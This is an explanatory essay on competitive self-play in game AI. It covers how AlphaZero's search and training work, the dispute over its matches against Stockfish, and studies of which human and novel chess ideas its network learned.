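# Competitive self-play: what AlphaZero shows about learning through competition, and where the argument stops

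## What self-play is, and the argument drawn from it

Competitive self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. In its purest form, the program starts with only the rules. It plays at random at first, and after each batch of games it adjusts itself to make the moves that led to wins more likely. The best-known example is AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way, and beat a champion chess program, a champion shogi program and DeepMind's own earlier Go program.

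Many people have concluded from this that competition between well-matched rivals produces intelligent innovation, in board games and elsewhere. Stating that conclusion exactly requires a few terms from game theory and machine learning.

### The terms, in a game with four counters

Put four counters on a table. Two players take turns, each removing one or two counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

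This is a *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, the two scores always add up to zero. It is also a game of *perfect information*, because both players can see everything that matters. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) puts chess, shogi and Go in the same class. Poker is not in this class, because players hide their cards.

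The +1 or −1 at the end is the *reward*. A program that learns from rewards does *reinforcement learning*. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) describes this as a loop in which the learner tries an action in some state and the environment returns a new state and a reward. Nobody supplies the correct move. In a two-player game the opponent is part of the environment, so the choice of opponent determines what the learner can learn from.

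A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. "Take one or two with equal probability" is a policy, and so is "always take one". The *value* of a position is the expected result of the game from there, and it depends on how both sides will play:

| Counters left | Best move | Value under perfect play | Value if both sides move at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take one | +1 | +1 |
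| 2 | take two | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | none (both moves lose) | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | take one | +1 | +0.25 |

(The values are those of the player whose turn it is. To get the random-play figure for four counters, average the two moves. Taking one leaves the opponent at −0.5, which is worth +0.5 to you, and taking two leaves the opponent at 0. The average is +0.25.)

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one given opponent. Suppose you face three counters, a lost position, and your opponent always takes one. If you take one, your opponent takes one of the remaining two, and you take the last counter and win. The same move would lose to an opponent who took both remaining counters.

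An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here, the first player takes one counter and then takes all that remain on their next turn, while the second player's strategy would exploit a mistake that the first player never makes. This is an equilibrium because the first player already wins and the second player cannot prevent it by changing strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent.

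Real games differ from this one mostly in size. Plaat puts the number of legal positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go, so no one can write out the table. Programs like AlphaZero instead use a neural network, a large adjustable formula that estimates the policy and the value from a position.

### Elo ratings

Without a table of true values, researchers measure strength by results, usually on the *Elo* scale. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula for that player's expected score per game is

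expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

With a rating gap of 0, the higher-rated player's formula reduces to that of an even match, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. With a gap of 400, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with a gap of 800 it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, from even to ten to one to a hundred to one. The second 400 points are as large a step on the scale as the first, but they raise the expected score over a hundred games only from about 91 to about 99.

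We can check the formula against a real match. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives ratings for two of DeepMind's Go programs, 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. With a gap of 327 points, the formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero will win about 87 games in a hundred. The programs then played a hundred games, at a much slower pace than in the rating tournament, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

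Ratings are hard to compare across games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the chess rating scale relative to those of shogi and Go.

### What counts as self-play

There are other ways to train a player, and the counter game shows how they differ from self-play.

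A program can learn to play by imitating people. It is trained on games by good human players to predict their moves, which is a form of *supervised learning*, the general name for learning from labelled examples. If those players tend to take two from a pile of four, the program will learn that blunder too.

A learner can also train against a fixed opponent, such as one that always takes one counter. With four counters left, the learner wins whether it takes one or two. If it takes one, the opponent leaves two and the learner takes both; if it takes two, the opponent leaves one and the learner takes that. The learner therefore has no reason to prefer the correct move. It has found a best response to this opponent, and further games will teach it nothing.

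In self-play, the opponent changes along with the learner. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If two copies of a program start with an even pile and always take one, the second player wins every game. Eventually the copy moving first tries taking both counters when two are left, and wins. Once both copies play this way, taking two from a pile of four, which used to be harmless, loses because the opponent takes the remaining two. The learner then has to find the one move that still works, which is to take one. No one had to write that lesson into the training, because it arose when the opponent learned the previous one.

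A *league* widens this to a pool of different opponents, past and present. In OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* (2017), simulated robots that wrestled and kicked balls learned to counter their training partners so precisely that they failed against new opponents. The researchers therefore matched each robot against several others, some from parallel training runs and some from earlier in training.

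### From Samuel's checkers to AlphaGo Zero

Self-play is nearly as old as game programming. Arthur Samuel began writing a checkers program for an IBM computer in 1949. According to Plaat, the program looked ahead through possible moves, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's coefficients based on the search results. *Self-Play Learning*, an undated secondary source from the You On AI Field Guide, says that Samuel played a copy with a frozen formula against another that kept adjusting, then promoted the improved copy and started again. Later versions also learned from professional games, and the program had reached amateur level by around the 1970s.

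Gerald Tesauro's backgammon programs came next. Neurogammon learned from an expert's evaluation of each position and reached an intermediate human level. TD-Gammon learned without an expert. Its network began with random weights and played both sides, and after every move it reduced the difference between its evaluations of successive positions. In Tesauro's words, "the neural network is learning from the results of playing against itself". Given only the raw board, TD-Gammon roughly matched Neurogammon. It needed hand-crafted features and some look-ahead search to reach world class, which it did in 1992.

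AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that made self-play famous, first learned from human games. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves in 160,000 games by strong players, refined it by self-play, and then trained a value network on 30 million self-play positions to predict the winner. During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to guide *tree search* (looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing). It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Plaat recalls that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

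AlphaGo Zero, unlike earlier versions, did not learn from human games. Silver and colleagues started it from random play in 2017, and in about three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0.

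The team also trained a second network of the same design on expert human games to measure how much the human data helped. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and shogi.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, which learned Go from scratch by self-play, without search during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at about AlphaGo's level.

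### The argument

The argument that people draw from this history has four premises:

1. AlphaZero became superhuman without human games.
2. Some of its play was new to experts.
3. Competition with an equal opponent produced these gains.
4. Competition would do the same in other fields.

The first two are reports about a program. The third is a claim about causes, and the last applies that cause to settings where nobody has run the experiment. People who make the argument don't always separate these, and most rely on one or two.

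In its announcements, DeepMind emphasized the absence of human games and the novelty of the play. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, DeepMind (2017) called the technique more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" and could learn from the strongest player in the world, "AlphaGo itself". A year later, DeepMind (2018) highlighted AlphaZero's habit of moving its shogi king to the centre of the board, against all shogi theory, while staying in control. An interviewee told MIT Technology Review about a chess game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row for a position "unthinkable according to the norms of chess".

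OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, put more emphasis on the value of an equally matched opponent. By August 2017, its program for a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 had gone in a month from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals. In *More on Dota 2*, OpenAI attributed this improvement to self-play, in which the data improves as the player does, whereas a supervised system can only be as good as its data. Two months later, in *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI wrote that self-play ensures the environment is "always the right difficulty for an AI to improve", and that it expected self-play to be a core part of powerful AI systems.

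The wrestling robots were the evidence for that. They had learned to tackle, duck and fake, though the researchers rewarded them at first only for basics such as standing and moving, and later only for winning. One robot that had trained at sumo also stayed on its feet in a simulated wind it had never encountered, while robots trained only to walk fell over. The blog post *Emergent complexity via multi-agent competition* (2018) quotes the research paper on these robots, which concluded that self-play can produce behaviours "far more complex than the environment itself".

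Researchers made stronger claims in private. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, sent Elon Musk and others an email, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities). He called self-play "magical" because agents of any ability, when put together, face exactly the right level of challenge. He said this was true of children and would be true of superintelligences. He argued that agents succeed in such a setting by becoming more intelligent "without bound", so simple rules yield "something out of nothing". In January 2018 his colleague Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a credible path in software, self-play among competing agents, "validated by Dota and AlphaGo".

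*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto by four DeepMind researchers, gives the fullest statement of the argument. It begins with a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones on alternate turns, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The researchers call the general idea an *autocurriculum*, a sequence of new challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. They define an innovation as a new, robust and repeatable ability to solve problems, and cite AlphaGo and AlphaZero as cases where self-play "really does seem to be able to continually generate novel innovations".

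Leibo and colleagues then extend the argument well beyond games. They point to early photosynthesizing organisms, which filled the air with oxygen and so set the conditions for everything that evolved to breathe it, and to human cultures, which keep changing the rules their members must adapt to. Their claim is more careful than the one in the emails. They offer a hypothesis about what happens "sometimes" and under certain conditions, and they treat cooperation, as well as competition, as a source of new challenges.

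Sutskever has since narrowed his version of the argument. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said self-play had interested him because it offered a way to make models from computing power alone, without data. He now thinks the older kind, in which agents compete directly, is "too narrow" and good mainly for skills like negotiation, conflict and strategy. He still suggested that competition more broadly could push a group of AI systems towards a diversity of approaches, because an agent that can see what its rivals are trying has a reason to try something else.

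## How AlphaZero learns from games against itself

AlphaZero's training involves more than competition, which matters when judging whether competition produced its gains. When AlphaZero plays against itself, it chooses every move using a tree search guided by its neural network. It then adjusts the network to better match the search results and the outcomes of the games, and plays the next games with the adjusted network.

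### What the network computes

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The output p is the policy for that position, and v is the estimated value for the side to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

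In chess, the input is a stack of 119 board-sized grids. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the previous seven positions. The rest record details such as castling rights and repeated positions. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero. The input contains no piece values, opening moves or advice about strategy. DeepMind did build in the rules, which the search needs to play out moves, and a few facts about each game, such as the typical number of legal moves. Training starts from random parameters, so the first values of p and v are meaningless.

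### How the search chooses where to look

During training AlphaZero made 800 visits before each move. A visit begins at the current position and follows moves through the positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates that new position once. The program then adds the resulting v to the running average of every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the game has ended there, the actual result takes the place of v. (The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which at this point played random moves to the end of the game.)

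At each step along the path, the program takes the move with the highest total of Q + U. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, writes out this rule, called PUCT, as it appeared in the AlphaGo Zero paper:

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value from earlier visits to move a in position s. U is a bonus that grows with P(s,a), the probability the network gave the move (its *prior*), and shrinks as N(s,a), the number of visits to that move, goes up. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts.

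Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let c be 1.25. The first two visits go to A and return an average value of 0.10. A's total is now 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √2 / 3, or about 0.45. B has no visits, so its Q counts as 0 and its total is just its bonus, 1.25 × 0.3 × √2, or about 0.53. The third visit therefore goes to B.

If B turns out well, the search might look like this after 100 visits:

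| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The totals come out nearly equal because the next visit always goes to the move with the highest total, and each visit lowers that move's bonus. B gets most of the visits because its value keeps its total high even with almost no bonus. C is nearly as good as B in this search but gets only ten visits because the network gave it a low prior.

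In DeepMind's published settings, c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits. ChessBase wrote that the program's search became wider as it went deeper. The increase in c is tiny over the 800 visits of a training move.

### What the network learns from the search and the result

When the search ends, AlphaZero turns the visit counts into probabilities. In the example, visit counts of 20, 70 and 10 become target probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, written π. The program picks its move according to π, and play continues until the game ends under the rules with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

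Each position then supplies two lessons. The network's p should have been closer to π, and its v should have been closer to z. The *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, combines them:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted v = 0.2 for a position and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44.

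The middle term measures how badly p matches π. It multiplies the logarithm of each of the network's probabilities by the corresponding target, adds them up and reverses the sign. In the example, the network's own probabilities give

−(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 1.18

If training brought p to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the term would fall to about 0.80, the lowest value possible for this target because the target spreads its probability over three moves. In practice a single adjustment moves p only slightly, since it has to improve the fit across 4,096 positions at once.

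The last term penalizes large parameters, which discourages the network from fitting the quirks of particular games. (Its c is a separate constant from the one in the search.)

Of the network's two training targets, only the game result, z, depends on who won. A 100-move game gives the network 100 sets of move probabilities, π, to imitate but only one result, and the program computes each π before the game ends. Results still affect the search because they train the value estimates, v, that the search averages. But much of the detailed training information comes from looking ahead, and the same loop can run without an opponent on any problem whose outcome can be scored.

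### Why the search improves on the network

Training the network to imitate π helps only if π is better than p, and the example shows why it usually is. With the values in the table, a player who chose moves using the network's probabilities, p, would expect an average value of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.34, or about 0.21. A player who used the search's probabilities, π, would expect about 0.33. As the network learns to imitate π, its own probabilities improve in the same way, so the next search starts from better priors.

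There is a more general argument. Grill and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to a simple problem. The problem is to find the probabilities π that maximize

(expected Q under π) − λ × KL(P, π)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the prior P. It is zero if they are identical. The number λ sets the price of moving away, and it falls as the number of visits grows.

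It follows that the exact solution can't have a lower expected Q than the prior. Keeping the prior unchanged is always an option and costs nothing, so any other choice must earn more than it pays in penalty. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) gives the solution as a formula,

π(a) = λ × P(a) / (Z − Q(a))

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With the values in the table, λ is about 0.12, and the formula gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.11, close to the visit shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With 10,000 visits and the same values, B would receive more than nine tenths of the probability.

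The visit counts match the exact solution less closely when there are few visits. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) reports that, for this reason, Grill and colleagues recommended using the exact solution instead.

All of this shows improvement only according to the search's own estimates. If the network misjudges a position badly enough, the search can raise its expected Q and still choose a worse move. The final result of each game ties the estimates to the real game.

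In the counter game from the previous section, even a short search reaches finished games when one or two counters are left, so it gets exact values, which the network then learns. In later rounds, a search from three or four counters reaches positions that the network already evaluates correctly, so its estimates there improve too. Accuracy spreads backwards from the end of the game. This process is the same in chess, but it takes millions of games.

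AlphaZero's search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so errors in them also tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues offered this as a reason why the search works well with a neural network. Chess programs usually used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes the best reply at every step and skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. It scores a move by the single position at the end of the best line, so one large evaluation error can determine which move it chooses.

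AlphaGo Zero had already used this cycle for Go. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the network strengthens the search, which then produces better moves and stronger self-play in the next round.

### Which copy supplies the games

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in how they decide which version of the network plays the training games. AlphaGo Zero kept a "best player" that generated all of them. After each round of training, the new network played a match against the best player and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

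AlphaZero has no such test. It keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest parameters, so a bad update immediately affects the next games. The risk proved manageable, since Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that all their independent training runs reached similar strength. AlphaZero also drew training positions from the most recent million games, so a few poor games could make up only a small part of the data.

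In both programs, the two sides of a training game use the same network, which makes the opponents exactly equal. Left alone, equal and strong players might repeat the same games over and over. AlphaZero avoids this in two ways:

- Before each search it mixes the network's priors for the current position with random noise, in proportions of three quarters to one quarter, so that the search sometimes examines moves the network would dismiss.
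- For the first 30 moves of a training game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. In the example it would play B 70% of the time and A 20%. After that it plays the most-visited move.

This variety has a price. Joshi points out that playing second-best moves on purpose weakens the games from which the network learns.

AlphaZero also dropped some features that suited only Go. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each one. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, and AlphaZero did not use the extra examples in chess, shogi or Go. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.

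### The scale of the training

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Training took 700,000 steps, and each step adjusted the network based on 4,096 positions. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, to generate the self-play games.

| Game | Total training time | Program used for comparison | Time to overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 4 hours |
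| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | 2 hours |
| Go | 13 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 30 hours |

Training was quick because it used so much hardware. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than five years on one chip. In the 2017 chess run, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, well over a thousand a second. Joshi estimates that training on this scale probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

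### The matches and the dispute over them

The 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues reports the main results. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The published match did not include the stronger version that DeepMind had trained for 40 days.

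The chess result had already caused an argument. DeepMind first announced it in December 2017, after a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes objections from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. He objected that each side had a fixed minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when it should spend longer on a move. He also said that the version of Stockfish was a year old, and that it ran more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, with a hash table (the memory that stores positions already analysed) too small for them. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions.

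One critic called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", because AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that Stockfish had played without an opening book, its usual set of prepared first moves. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, he called the match "dishonest", but he thought AlphaZero would still have won, by a smaller margin.

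DeepMind changed most of these conditions for its 2018 match. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish used the settings from its 2016 championship final, including tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | one minute per move | three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
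| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead implied by the score | about 100 | about 52 |

Both critics' objections had some merit, since the share of draws rose from 72% to 84% and AlphaZero's lead in Elo points roughly halved. But AlphaZero still won clearly, and DeepMind ran further matches to address the remaining complaints. AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish, close to Stockfish 9, by a similar margin. It also beat a version with a strong opening book, although *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) notes that this version won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played black.

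DeepMind also tested AlphaZero with less thinking time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time but fell behind with a thirtieth. It normally examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so with a tenth of the time it won while examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Silver and colleagues suggested that the network "may compensate" by concentrating the search on promising moves. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, took "may" as a sign that DeepMind's researchers were not sure.

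The complaint about hardware was harder to settle because the programs were designed for different chips. AlphaZero used four TPUs for the match, and DeepMind compared the speed of each to that of a high-end graphics card. ChessBase pointed out that a $1,200 card performed about as well, so four of them fell well short of a supercomputer.

Outsiders couldn't run AlphaZero to check its results. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), a chess programmer asked DeepMind to release the code and networks. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, replied that the code was too closely tied to Google's systems to release and that the published algorithms were detailed enough for others to reproduce.

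Volunteers outside DeepMind reproduced AlphaZero's results with Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same method, and entered it in public tournaments. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in February 2019, it lost to Stockfish by a single game, with 9 wins, 10 losses and 81 draws, according to the table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*. This result is better evidence for the method than any match DeepMind ran, because DeepMind controlled neither the program nor the conditions.

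### How the strongest chess programs work now

Later versions of Stockfish are probably stronger at chess than AlphaZero was. By 2021, the Stockfish developers estimated that version 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, a top program of 2016. AlphaZero had led Stockfish 8 by only about 52 points, though gains against earlier versions don't carry over exactly to other opponents.

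Stockfish has also adopted part of AlphaZero's approach. In 2018 it evaluated positions using human-designed features, such as king safety and pawn structure. It now uses a neural network that is small enough to run on ordinary processors and quick to update after each move. It still relies on alpha-beta search. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18, released in early 2026, can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

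Leela Chess Zero has moved away from a different part of AlphaZero's design, its *convolutional* network, in which each square repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. Silver and colleagues noted that this suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The project's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that Leela's older networks had trouble with pieces far apart. The team replaced them with the kind of network behind today's language models, the transformer, which can relate distant squares directly.

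Stockfish beat Leela in the championship final of summer 2025 by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws. In the next final, which ended in April 2026, it won its twelfth title in a row, beating a newer program called Reckless by 59 points to 41.

Stockfish's training is closer to supervised learning than to AlphaZero's self-play loop. Its network learns to predict the evaluations that a stronger but slower network has assigned to positions. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. The strongest chess program therefore gets much of its judgement from imitating a network from a project that used self-play to train its networks.

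## What AlphaZero found that people had not

People who say that AlphaZero discovered new strategies may mean that nobody had played them before, that they are better than what people play, or that people can now learn them. Evidence for one of these need not support the others. For example, a random player makes many moves that no grandmaster has made, but that doesn't make them good, and a program can win with moves whose purpose nobody can explain to a student.

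### Human openings that it found again

People already knew much of what AlphaZero found. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered the common human chess openings by itself and played them often during training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, deviating from it on the first move.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) followed the network's opening preferences over a million training steps. For the first 25,000 steps, the network rated White's twenty possible first moves about equally, including the terrible ones. It then quickly came to favour the two most popular human choices, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Some preferences didn't last. When both sides had started with the king's pawn, for example, the network favoured pushing the queen's pawn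 next before switching to the standard human move, bringing out a knight.

Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied. In the surviving games from before 1800, first moves are about as varied as a choice among 1.3 equally likely options. By the end of the twentieth century, that figure was about 3.7. AlphaZero started at 20 and narrowed to 7 or 8, although the deliberate randomness in its training games raises the final number.

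Chance also affects what a training run finds. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black can reply with a pawn move or with a knight move called the Berlin defence. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, championed it. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In two runs, it gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and in the other two it gave nearly as much to the pawn move. The two moves are about equally good in theory, so neither preference should be treated as a discovery.

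The pattern in Go was similar. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero includes a timeline of several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences professionals play, that the program found during training. It later played variants that nobody had known more often than the standard ones. It was slow to learn ladders, in which one side chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, although beginners learn them almost at once.

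### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues also looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They sampled positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the activity of the network's units for each position. They tried to predict a concept, such as king safety, from a weighted sum of a small number of units. If the prediction works on new positions, the network must carry information about the concept in a fairly direct form. They repeated this for each layer and for many stages of training, testing for the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 concepts of their own.

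After about 32,000 training steps, many concepts became much easier to predict. By 64,000 steps, the units in the middle of the network could account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own value estimates from human concepts. Material, the count of pieces on each side, began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. The weights for the different pieces settled close to the textbook values after 128,000 steps.

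Kramnik, a co-author, assessed the same period by going through samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program, before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material, and the version at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it understood attacks on the king. His judgments agree well with the measurements.

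The method has two limits. A successful prediction doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, since the network may contain something else that usually occurs with that concept. And the researchers could test only for concepts that people had already defined, so this part of their work provides a lot of evidence about what AlphaZero rediscovered but very little about whether it found anything new.

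### A queen sacrifice with no immediate return

Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, give an example that depends on the position of a single pawn. They showed a grandmaster a position in which White has to place a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5, from which it soon retreats to e3 anyway. One of the lines that AlphaZero calculated continues like this:

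| White | Black | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Bg5 | h6 | White's bishop faces a knight, and Black pushes a pawn one square to chase the bishop away. |
| 10. Be3 | O-O | The bishop retreats. Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawn that has just moved. |
| 11. Nxd4 | exd4 | The players exchange knights. |
| 12. Qxd4 | Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn. Black's other knight jumps aside, so that the bishop behind it now attacks the queen. |
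| 13. hxg4 | Bxd4 | White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight. Black takes the queen. |
| 14. Bxd4 | | White takes the bishop. |

Chess players count a queen as nine points, a knight and bishop together as six, and a pawn as one. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which is a bad trade by that count. Players normally sacrifice a queen only when checkmate or a larger gain follows within a few moves. Here neither follows, and White goes on bringing out pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6, which the apparently wasted bishop move was meant to provoke, has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

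After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Black doesn't have to allow the sacrifice, and in AlphaZero's main line Black avoids it and is only slightly worse. People already provoked pawn weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but the experts were surprised that AlphaZero provoked a weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice, with the reward so far off.

### Move 37

The most famous surprise in Go came from AlphaGo, in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Go players surround territory, which is easiest near the edges of the board. A stone on the third line from the edge helps secure points there, while a stone on the fourth has more influence on the centre.

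Lee had a white stone on the fourth line. AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a black stone placed diagonally above Lee's, on the fifth line. White usually answers by pushing along underneath the black stone, and Black then extends above. The two sides may repeat this several times, and each time White gains another strip of territory along the edge while Black gains a longer wall facing the centre. Professionals made this trade against stones on the third line, where White's strip is narrow. Against a stone on the fourth line the strip is wider, and professionals conventionally considered that too much to give away.

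AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose Move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, and went on to win the game. The move is poor evidence for what self-play can find without human examples, because AlphaGo first learned from human games, but it does show a program departing from the patterns of play it learned from those games.

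Neither example proves that the new idea is better than the old one. Winning their matches shows that AlphaZero and AlphaGo were strong overall, but a strong player can win a game despite a doubtful move. The assessment of the queen sacrifice also relies on computer analysis rather than proof, because nobody has solved chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The queen sacrifice came from an attempt to find such ideas systematically. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a particular weighting of its units. They searched for concepts in four steps:

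1. They took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for the simplest weighting that scored the chosen line higher (or, for things a player wants to avoid, lower) at every step.
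3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. An early version of AlphaZero, which rarely agreed with the final one on positions illustrating the concept, trained on some of those positions and then faced others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

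The last step tests novelty indirectly, by comparing how AlphaZero's network represents 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the representations of AlphaZero's positions spanned about 5% more independent directions than those of the human positions. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the comparison covers far less than everything people have played.

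Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Without being told what the concepts were, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

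| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

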